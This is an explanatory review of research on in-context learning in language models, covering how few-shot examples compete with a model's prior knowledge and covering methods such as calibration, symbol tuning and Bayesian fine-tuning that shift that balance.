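Ten rows cut the error for numerical columns by more than half in every table, while the error for categorical columns fell more slowly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt gave averages and other statistics for numerical columns but category frequencies only for the label. "Lock-in" is also too strong a word for the average results, since with a hundred rows the error for categories was about as low as for numbers in two of the three tables.

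Most of the remaining error was in eight columns with 12 or more possible values. Their errors stayed above 0.21 in both models, compared with about 0.16 or less for the other categorical columns. The worst column listed 494 job titles and had errors of 0.83 and 0.90, but a hundred rows are too few to learn the frequencies of that many titles.

Columns with 12 to 16 possible values are better evidence. A program that copied the frequencies in a random hundred rows would have an error of about 0.12 to 0.14 on these columns, compared with 0.21 to 0.58 for the models. For the type of transaction, Qwen2.5-7B's error fell from 0.68 with no examples to 0.31 with a hundred. If the model was blending its initial frequencies with those in the rows, the initial ones must still have had a weight of at least a third, equivalent to at least 50 extra rows. That is far too much weight for frequencies that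 were so wrong.

Neither model generated any fraudulent transactions from the prompt, although the prompt stated that 0.58% of transactions were fraudulent, which would be about 58 in 10,000. A simpler explanation for this result is the researchers' sampling setting, a common one that discards the least probable tokens once the others cover 95% of the probability. With this setting, even a model that gave fraud a probability of exactly 0.58% in every row would never have generated a fraudulent transaction.

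Pelusi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a tenth of each table with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Qwen2.5-7B's average error for categories then fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, about a fifth of its error with a hundred examples. So the model could generate nearly the right frequencies. But fine-tuning used at least 1,116 rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. Mistral-7B improved much less, and on the bank table its error fell only from 0.15 to 0.14.

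### Would larger models do better?

Larger models might give their initial frequencies less weight, as the largest models did with flipped labels. But prior weight varied widely among the large models that Ma and colleagues tested, so size doesn't predict it well.

Instruction tuning may matter more. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared models with 8 to 14 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, on tasks where the examples have to override the prior, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24. Pelusi and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of pretraining.

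A model may also learn the right frequencies but fail to reproduce them. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, by requesting random values from 15 distributions stated in the prompt. When each value was requested separately, ten of the models matched none of the distributions. It appears that most models answered 1 nearly every time when asked for a value that should be 1 with a probability of 0.7. The failure was in sampling, since the models had no examples to learn from, and it affected models with far more than 7 billion weights. Larger models could therefore generate the wrong mix of rows even if they updated correctly on the examples.

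### What decides which failure occurs

Whether a model keeps its knowledge does not seem to depend on how accurate that knowledge is. GPT-5.2's use of the law fell by about 20 points in both economics and geoscience, although when it had no examples, the solutions it derived from the law were right 88% of the time in economics and only 54% in geoscience. Pelusi and colleagues' models kept frequencies that were badly wrong.

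A more likely factor is how easily a model can turn the examples into an answer. In the cooling problem, averaging two similar cases gives a plausible time with much less work than finding the room temperature. No row in a table offers such a shortcut, because getting the frequencies right requires the model to tally a column across a hundred rows and then generate values at random in the same proportions.

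Whether a shortcut hurts depends on what the model would have done without it. Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific terms in their problems with invented ones, so the model could no longer recognise which law applied. With no examples, accuracy in economics fell to 2.5%, and ten examples raised it to 40%. With the real terms, ten examples had lowered accuracy by 16 points.

This explanation is tentative because the two main studies used different models and required different kinds of output. Researchers could test it by showing one model a hundred rows and asking it both to state the frequency of each category and to generate new rows. If the model stated the frequencies correctly but generated the wrong mix, it would have learned from the examples, and the error would come from its sampling.

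## Can a few examples teach a model something absent from its training?

If examples can only shift probability among hypotheses a model already has, they can't teach it a truly new domain, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero. But a model might also build new hypotheses from parts it knows. Suppose it knows ten operations on a list of words, such as sorting the words or translating them into French. These make 1,000 chains of three operations and 100,000 chains of five. Most of these chains will never have occurred in training, but a model that can combine operations freely will give each of them some probability.

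A model needs more evidence to choose among more hypotheses. If a wrong chain of operations still produces the right output for one input in ten, about one wrong chain of three operations will fit three examples, and there is only a 1% chance that any will fit five. With chains of five operations, about one wrong chain will still fit all five examples. So a model can go well beyond its training by recombining what it knows, but a handful of examples is enough to identify only fairly short combinations.

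### What counts as new?

Researchers disagree about whether models can learn new tasks from examples partly because they have used "new" for three kinds of task. The first kind belongs to a family the model saw in training, such as a linear function with slopes that never occurred there. The second combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. The third depends on a kind of relation that was missing from training.

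Nobody can search a model's training text for everything that resembles a task, so it is hard to establish how new the task is. Test questions also leak into training data. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found contamination levels between 1% and 45% in widely used benchmarks. A task can be familiar even when its data is private. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote private Slack messages, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* that the models may have trained on other authorship problems.

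Niu and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by building tasks from random tokens. In one task, each example is a short random sequence followed by its second token, such as "40 ids node -> ids" and "Tim crane yes -> crane", and the model has to infer the rule. The researchers gave such tasks to copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training.

Niu and colleagues found that language models could follow patterns in random sequences they were very unlikely to have seen before, so the models were not just repeating memorised text. But the models did worse when the tokens were rare, whereas a general algorithm, such as a program that copies the second item in a list, would work equally well with any items. The researchers conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of a general algorithm.

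Models already get plenty of practice at copying an item from a fixed position, because ordinary text contains tables and lists. The result is therefore better evidence that models can apply familiar operations to unfamiliar material than that they can learn new ones. It also suggests that models could apply even a simple rule less reliably to a laboratory's private codes if the codes are made of unusual tokens.

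### Choosing the nearest known function

To be sure what the training data contained, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers themselves, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Every input was a list of 20 random numbers. They trained one transformer only on linear functions, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. They trained another on quadratic functions, which square each number first, and a third on functions computed by small neural networks. They then gave each transformer up to about 100 examples of all three kinds of function.

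Each transformer reached an error near zero on the kind of function it had trained on. On quadratic functions, the error of the transformer trained on linear ones approached that of a linear function fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. It behaved as if the examples had to come from a linear function and it only needed to find the weights.

Suppose the rule is y = 2x², and a learner that can only multiply its single input by a slope sees five examples, with inputs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and outputs of 8, 2, 0, 2 and 8. The best slope is 0, because the negative inputs lower it exactly as much as the positive ones raise it. For an input of 3, the learner predicts 0 instead of 18. A thousand more examples spread evenly around zero would not change the slope. The inputs in the experiment were also as likely to be negative as positive, so the best linear function was useless there too.

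The transformers' errors support this interpretation. A linear function of 20 numbers can match 20 examples exactly, but often only with extreme weights, so its error on new inputs jumps at 20 examples. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions showed the same jump when tested on a new kind of function.

Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three kinds of function and tested it on four others, including cubic and square-root functions. It did about as well on each as the best of the transformers trained on a single kind. It apparently used the examples to select the most suitable kind of function from its training. Training on more linear functions, up to a million, did not make transformers any better at quadratic ones, although Raventós and colleagues had found that far fewer were enough for new linear functions.

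The same limit applied to arbitrary labels. A transformer trained with many different labels could use ones it had never seen, as long as a linear function determined which label was right. It failed when the function was quadratic, even though the examples included the correct labels. This supports the earlier suspicion that success with "foo" and "bar" depends on already knowing the distinction the labels mark.

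It is much less certain how far this extends to language models, because they train on far more than three kinds of function. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a task in which each word's label depended on a random formula applied to the numbers that represent the word inside the model. Even with hundreds of examples, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. But the formula used only 30 of the 4,096 numbers for each word, and nothing indicated which 30. A small transformer trained on the task learned it, which the researchers take as evidence that the task was not too hard in itself. However, the transformer's version of the task had only 20 numbers per word, so it was probably much easier.

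Another of their tests, closer to ordinary use, paired each word with an answer spelled backwards, such as a country with its capital reversed. Llama-3-8B was more likely to reverse the country's name than to find the capital and reverse that. Finding a capital and reversing a word are both familiar operations, so the model seems to have had trouble combining them. It may also have been bad at reversing words, as GPT-3 was.

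### When examples outweigh an unfamiliar instruction

Sometimes only the wording of a task is new to a model. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) ask when examples can correct such a misunderstanding.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the error of an idealised Bayesian predictor shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows:

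error ≤ βe^(−αN)

Here N is the number of examples, and α measures how well each one distinguishes the right task from its closest alternative. β includes the effects that do not grow with N, such as that of the misleading instruction. The right task must have been part of training, the examples must distinguish it from every other task, and the instruction must stay the same throughout the prompt.

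Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 4 to 1. Five examples bring the odds to about even, and ten make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right task. But if every example comes with its own misleading instruction that favours the wrong task by 5 to 1, each new example makes the wrong task more likely, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

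The proof also assumes that the instruction's influence extends smoothly from familiar to unfamiliar wording and remains finite. Without this assumption, if training never paired an instruction with the right task, Bayes' rule would reduce that task's probability to zero as soon as the instruction appeared. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the training data do not determine how the influence extends. For a real model, the bound has an extra term for the difference between the model and the ideal predictor, and more examples may not reduce it. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect examples to correct for odd wording, but does not prove that they will in any particular language model.

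In a small experiment on this point, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B-A22B up to 50 examples of three-digit addition written with a multiplication sign, and tracked how much each new example changed the probability of the correct digits. The changes were large at first and then shrank. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, large changes continued even in long prompts. The theory predicts this pattern, but the researchers used a single test problem, and multiplication signs are familiar to any language model.

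They have stronger evidence that the choice of examples matters. Pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "capital" and "largest city", but pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital". In a task that paired countries with sports, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 16% and the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 20% when given eight ambiguous examples. With eight examples of distinctive national sports, they scored 56% and 60%. Both models had evidently already learned the rule, so their low scores came from a lack of evidence for it in the ambiguous examples.

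### Building a new task from known steps

Tong and colleagues also consider tasks that were absent from training but can be split into steps that were present. In their framework, a model can't select the whole task, because the task has a prior of zero, but it can identify and carry out each step. They prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. If each of five steps fails 2% of the time, the whole procedure fails at most 10% of the time. If one of those steps were unfamiliar and failed 40% of the time, it would add more to this limit than the other four combined.

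The researchers accept that this is a standard way to add up errors. It doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes that someone has already supplied the right steps and that the examples show the result of each one. Five examples that give only inputs and final outputs don't meet that condition, so the model would first have to work out the steps. The theorem is consistent with the idea that AI agents succeed at unfamiliar tasks by combining familiar steps, but it doesn't prove it.

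To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on six-digit addition and then tested it on seven-digit addition. One plan split each problem into six-digit and one-digit additions, multiplication by ten and a final step that combined the results. A second plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, and the model did worse with it than when answering directly. The researchers had given the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the seven-digit additions. The comparison confirms that a bad step can ruin a plan, but it doesn't show that a model can combine steps without practice in each of them.

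Even a model that has learned every part of a task may fail to combine them. The small transformer in the wind tunnel mostly failed when it had to decode a symbol and then add to it. A large language model can write down its intermediate results, which may be the main reason to expect it to do better.

### Learning from a prior that rules nothing out

Another way to prepare a model for new domains is to train it on material so varied that almost anything has some prior probability. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million weights without any human language. Each training sequence came from a new random program with 8 to 32 linked variables, which changed over time according to randomly chosen equations. At each step, eight of the variables, each read as on or off, formed one byte, the unit in which computers store text.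 Since no program appeared twice, the model could predict a sequence well only by working out how that sequence behaved.

The programs also included random noise, which gave every possible sequence at least a tiny probability. The prior therefore ruled out no sequence, unlike the prior in Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset.

With its weights fixed, the model then read Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Its uncertainty started at 8 bits per byte, equivalent to guessing among all 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes, it fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The figures for different languages are not directly comparable, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

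Ordinary compression programs are a useful comparison because they also learn patterns from a file, without any built-in knowledge of its language. The model's broad prior helped in every domain the researchers tested. The model needed about 15% fewer bits than the best of three simple compressors on source code and recorded speech, but only 2.5% fewer on DNA.

The model also needed a lot of evidence. Even after a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted text less well than ordinary language models do. It needed thousands of examples to learn to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples showing which of two three-digit numbers was larger, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. A prior spread over so many hypotheses can give little probability to any one of them, so five examples barely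 narrow it down.

These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, because real text probably resembles some of the random programs much more closely than a quadratic function resembles a linear one. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed their programs to share statistical features with text, such as a few very common symbols and long-distance connections. They also chose training settings based on how well models transferred to natural language. The model never saw a human language in training, but these choices still built in some knowledge about language. It also learned only to predict text, which falls far short of understanding or translating it.

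### A language from one grammar book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on translation with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The models could use a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference version.

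The best language model scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models were further behind when writing Kalamang, which makes sense because writing good English requires much less new knowledge.

The grammar book explains the language and gives example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. A conventional translation model that they fine-tuned on sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the whole book. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

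The models did learn something from the examples that was almost certainly missing from their training, but it was mainly Kalamang words and phrases. They already knew how to translate and how to write English. They were also given far more than a handful of examples. Five sentence pairs can teach a model a few of the words they contain, but no others.

### When the prompt supplies the rules

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the test that includes fictional legal systems, has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, all written by experts. The contexts supply new knowledge, which the experts created by inventing material, altering real facts or using very obscure sources. Without the contexts, the one model the researchers tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so knowledge from training was of little use by itself. With the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%, and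 GPT-5.1 did best.

These scores understate how well the models learn, because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria in a run where it solved 22.6% of the tasks. Only 281 of the roughly 1,470 failed tasks missed by a single criterion, so the paper overstates the case when it describes most failures as near misses. In those 281 tasks, about three-quarters of the missed criteria concerned local rules, such as a required warning label, rather than facts.

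Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the context's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists taken from other tasks lowered the score, so the benefit did not come just from extra checking. GPT-5.1's lists covered 94% of the criteria about local rules, so the model could find nearly all of these rules when asked to list them, but it often failed to apply them when it answered directly.

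Most of CL-bench tests whether a model can apply rules given in the context. One category includes tasks where the model has to infer patterns from data, which is closer to learning from examples. The average score in that category was 11.8%, and Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws is harder than applying them. But the category also includes simulated environments, and its contexts are longer than average, which lowers scores throughout the benchmark. On experimental data alone, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks, more than its overall score. Inferring a law from data may therefore be less difficult than the category's average suggests.

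Scores have improved since February 2026, though the published figures don't yet cover the newest models. In May, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, listed GPT-5.4 as the new leader on CL-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth out of 36 models with 20.8%, a score that would have put it third among the original ten. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test from April, uses material such as long group chats and scattered records of daily activities. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks, which suggests that models struggle with messy contexts even when the knowledge in them is ordinary.

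## What can shift the balance between prior and examples?

Someone can make a model rely more or less on its examples by changing the prior, the strength the model gives to each example, or the number of examples. In the film prompt, a reasoner that starts with odds of 19 to 1 for the usual meaning of the labels, and treats each label as 60% reliable, still favours that meaning after five examples that contradict it. It would favour flipped labels if its prior odds were 7 to 1, if it treated each label as 65% reliable, or if it saw eight contradicting examples.

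### Wording the prompt

The easiest way to shift the balance is to state how the examples were collected and how reliable they are. This should change how strongly each example counts as evidence, but not the prior. For instance, the model should give more weight to labels that two people checked and less to readings from one doubtful thermometer.

It is unclear whether models respond to such statements correctly, because most tests use other kinds of statements, and their results are mixed. Small models largely ignored a stated coin bias, and telling models that labels were flipped helped only when there were few examples. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that the apparent source of evidence could greatly change how much a model updated on it.

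The evidence is stronger for instructions that describe the task. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-PaLM models on 11 classification tasks with four examples per class. The table gives average accuracy; guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size | Ordinary labels, instruction | Ordinary labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
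|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 61.6% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 50.5% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 58.1% |

With arbitrary labels, an instruction raised the largest model's accuracy by 12.6 points but did not improve the smallest model's. The instruction changes the prior over tasks by specifying which distinction matters, so the model needs the examples only to determine which label goes with which category.

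Renaming labels also changes the prior, because "foo" and "bar" have no prior association with praise or complaint. This helps when the original labels are flipped, since models learn arbitrary labels more easily than flipped ones, and the user can translate the answers back. When the labels have their ordinary meaning, renaming them discards useful information. It lowered the largest Flan-PaLM's score by 11.5 points with an instruction and 19.3 without one. Ma and colleagues' results showed the same trade-off for renaming table columns.

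Asking a model to reason before it answers could make each example influence the answer more, because the model can work out in writing what the example implies. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on a task where models recommend flights to simulated users and must infer each user's preferences from earlier choices. Reasoning first brought no meaningful improvement. They did not test models trained to reason at length, which might do better.

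### Adding examples

In theory, adding examples increases the evidence without changing the prior or the strength of each example. Longer context windows have made it practical to add many more. According to *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and others, 2024) showed that models can keep improving up to hundreds or thousands of examples.

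Confavreux and colleagues adapted one of that paper's tasks. They gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a hidden straight line each pair fell on. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but traces of the prior remained even with 200 per class. The model tended to draw the line too close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, as if the label depended on which number was larger. A prior equivalent to ten examples would have a weight of only 0.02 after 400 real ones, so the model was not simply adding up the evidence.

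The order of the labels could also override the examples. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation, so it gave every test pair the same label, even pairs that the prompt had just shown with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect, so shuffling the examples should usually prevent this.

More examples don't help a model that barely uses them. In the flight task, extending the interaction from five rounds to 30 made no meaningful difference. More examples can also improve a model's answers without making its confidence better calibrated. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, but the gap between confidence and accuracy changed erratically and sometimes widened.

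### Correcting the output

A user can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the probabilities that come out. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced a method called contextual calibration after finding that the order of four examples could move the accuracy of a small GPT-3 on film reviews from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, came near its end or were common in training text. To measure this bias, they replaced the new review with "N/A", which should favour neither label, and then divided it out. With two labels, the correction is

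corrected odds = odds for the review / odds for "N/A"

In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, or odds of 1.62. Suppose it gives a lukewarm review a 58% chance, or odds of 1.38. The correction divides 1.38 by 1.62, which gives odds of 0.85, or a 46% chance, so the label changes to "negative". A review at 90% drops to 85% and keeps its label. The correction moves the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 61.8%.

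With four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where that model was already accurate, the gain was less than a percentage point.

The correction changes only the prior over labels, and it assumes that the labels are equally common. If 80% of the new reviews are positive, some preference for "positive" is right. A user who knows this can multiply the corrected odds by 4, which makes the lukewarm review 77% likely to be positive. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the scores of every zero-shot system on a financial news dataset and a hate speech dataset, by 7.6 to 27 points. According to *RBCorr* (2026), two newer methods generally improve accuracy more: its own correction, and batch calibration, which estimates the bias from real inputs instead of "N/A".

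*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that these methods all predict "positive" when the log odds exceed some reference value, and differ only in that value. Using a single reference value for all reviews therefore can't make a model follow flipped labels, because if the model gives "positive" a higher probability for praise than for complaint, changing the value doesn't change that ranking.

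A reference that varies with the review can reverse the ranking, and one variant in the same paper uses the model's zero-shot odds for that review. Suppose a model gives a glowing review a 95% chance of being positive with no examples and a 70% chance after examples with flipped labels. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a corrected chance of 11%, which matches the flipped labels. But this removes the whole prior, including the parts that are right. If correctly labelled examples move the same review from 95% to 94%, the corrected chance is 45%, and the review is wrongly classified as negative.

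*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the label prior separately for each prompt. The method records how improbable each example's label was under the model's predictions just before the label appeared, since a surprising label should shift those predictions more than an expected one. A small added network uses this sequence to estimate how much to correct each label. With three examples per prompt, average accuracy over eight datasets rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average by 1.3 points. But the added network needs labelled training data, which someone with only a handful of examples doesn't have.

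Calibration also needs a fixed list of possible answers (*Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, 2026), so it can't correct a free-form answer such as a translation.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning changes the model's prior about labels in general. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the method, fine-tuned the Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers, words or strings of letters. The model could then predict a label only by using the examples in the prompt. Training on many such prompts should make the model more likely to infer what the labels mean from the examples in each new prompt.

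On new tasks with arbitrary labels and an instruction, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.4% for the 62-billion-parameter model and from 70.7% to 80.0% for the largest. Although the training included only text classification, it also improved performance on tasks that apply a rule to a list of numbers, such as "remove the last element". This suggests that the training both weakened the models' prior about labels and made them give more weight to examples.

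Symbol tuning made the models much better at following flipped labels, with average gains of 26.5 to 34 points depending on size, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance on this test. Afterward, the average was still not significantly better than guessing, although the models clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets.

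The smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels and an instruction fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, apparently because it had lost part of a useful prior.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu and colleagues tried to teach models how much to update. In each round of their flight task, the model chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, then learns which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian that starts with all 624 possible sets of preferences equally probable picks the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above guessing. Llama 3 70B did best of the eight models tested without this training, at 58%.

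The researchers then fine-tuned three of the smaller models in two ways, either on recommendations of the flight the user actually wanted or on the ideal Bayesian's best guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds. They trained the models only on flights but tested them on flights, hotels and real products from a shopping site. The table gives the final accuracy of Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
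|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that training on the Bayesian's guesses teaches a model to maintain uncertainty. Another likely reason this works better than training on correct answers is that the guesses contain less noise. After one round, even the ideal Bayesian is right only 58% of the time, because the correct answer often depends on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, while the Bayesian's guess depends only on information the model has also seen. With enough training data, this noise should average out and the gap between the two methods should narrow.

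A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma. The model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal Bayesian on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference, unlike in the coin and flipped-label tests. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the one trained on guesses. That model's recommendations were about as good as its internal estimates allowed, while the model trained on correct answers didn't use all the information in its estimates. Copying estimates into it from the model trained on guesses helped, but didn't close the gap.

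Bayesian teaching mainly increases the weight models give each example, but it also trains in a particular prior, in this case one that doesn't assume people prefer cheap flights. This matters with real people, because most have predictable tastes. The original models did well with real people from the first round but then failed to improve. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, but they clearly beat the originals in only some model families. All these tasks also involve inferring a person's preferences from choices, so it is unclear whether the training would help with flipped labels or laboratory data.

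### Supplying the prior as data

In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) put the prior into the prompt as data. Their prompts begin with several related datasets, marked as background, followed by the few examples from the new dataset. The inference is the same as with Goodman's bags of marbles. The method changes only the prior, which a user can replace by supplying different datasets.

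Researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial problems, with 20 related datasets of 50 examples each, and its predictions closely matched those of ideal Bayesian methods. To check that it wasn't simply treating the related datasets as more examples, they varied those datasets while holding five target examples fixed. The predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to those of one who pooled all 1,005 examples. A transformer without the related datasets did worse with five target examples but caught up as their number grew.

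The method also helped with real temperature records. Given two related datasets from the same region, the network assigned about 36% more probability density to the actual temperatures, and the gain held in the following year. But when Zhu and colleagues trained the network on the first half of 2019 and tested it on the second, adding the related datasets raised the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. The datasets had seemed helpful in a check on late June, but that data was too similar to the training data to reveal the problem.

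This network was built for the purpose. An ordinary language model given tables from five other laboratories might not treat them as background.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the prior, so it might weaken the prior. Confavreux and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the same "Baz" and "Rud" examples they had used in prompts. With equal numbers of examples, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the prompted one, but it was more confident and its line was pulled less strongly toward the diagonal.

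The fine-tuned model's representations of different number pairs collapsed into two groups, one per label, while the prompted model kept more detail about each pair. The researchers suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse from few examples. A strong prior also helps when it is right, and prompting worked best when the true line lay along the diagonal or one of the axes. The evidence comes from simple classification tasks and medium-sized models, so it is a weak basis for choosing between prompting and fine-tuning in other settings.

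### Computing outside the model

A user who doubts that a model will weigh the examples correctly can ask it only for the prior, then update that prior by formula. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 to translate three descriptions of a coin into beta priors, then updated each on eight heads and two tails.

| Description of the coin | Gemini's prior | Predicted chance of heads after the flips | Prior weight |
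|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1,1) | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Believed fair, with some confidence | Beta(5,5) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Strongly biased towards heads | Beta(18,2) | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The updating is exact and anyone can inspect the prior weight, which is hidden when the model answers directly. But the result is only as good as the stated prior. The description of the fair coin included the words "quite confident", but Beta(5,5) is equivalent to only ten imaginary flips, and under it a coin that lands on heads 30% of the time is still quite plausible. Huang's test is a proof of concept, in which Gemini mostly converted words into numbers and needed little knowledge of its own.

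In *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression analysis*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini to suggest priors for how patient characteristics affect heart disease and how ingredients affect the strength of concrete. Every model got the direction of every effect right. Each offered a narrower and a wider set of priors and expressed more confidence in the narrower set, which often fitted the data worse. All three models' priors, for instance, gave age a far larger effect on heart disease than it had in the data. Two of the models centred their wider priors on zero, which left out the direction of the effects.

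Exact updating makes an overconfident prior more dangerous in one respect, because the formula gives the prior all the weight its stated confidence implies. Mixing that prior with a vague one, as clinical statisticians do, would limit the harm.

Calculating an answer from a model's estimates can work well when the estimates are better than the model's use of them. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate each user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from those ratings. This generally beat asking the models for a recommendation directly. The method requires a problem simple enough to write as a formula, which the shopping task was not.

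### Checking the balance with six examples

The examples can help a user decide whether to shift the balance. Dhar and colleagues treat them as a small validation set. A network uses how well the model predicted each example from the earlier ones to adjust the model's confidence in its next answer. This cut the average calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

A simpler version needs no extra network. Suppose a chemist has six compounds that a new test has labelled "active" or "inactive". For each compound, the chemist asks the model for the label twice, once with no examples and once with the other five labelled compounds in the prompt, and records the probability it gives to the true label each time. Both prompts should list the two permitted labels, so that knowing the label format doesn't affect the comparison. The log score is the natural logarithm of the recorded probability,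 and scores closer to zero are better.

| Compound | Probability, prior alone | Log score | Probability, other five | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| E | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| F | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Total | | −3.43 | | −3.03 |

The prediction based on the examples scores 0.4 higher than the one based on the prior, so it gives the six true labels a joint probability 1.5 times as high. An even blend of the two predictions scores −2.99, slightly better than either alone.

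This result is very rough. Leaving out compound C would make it favor the prior, while leaving out F would make it favor the examples by a factor of 4.5. The standard error of the difference, estimated from the spread across the six compounds, is about 1.6, nearly four times the difference itself. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the six predictions are not independent. Each compound is an example in five of the prompts, so one wrong label can distort five predictions as well as the scoring of the sixth.

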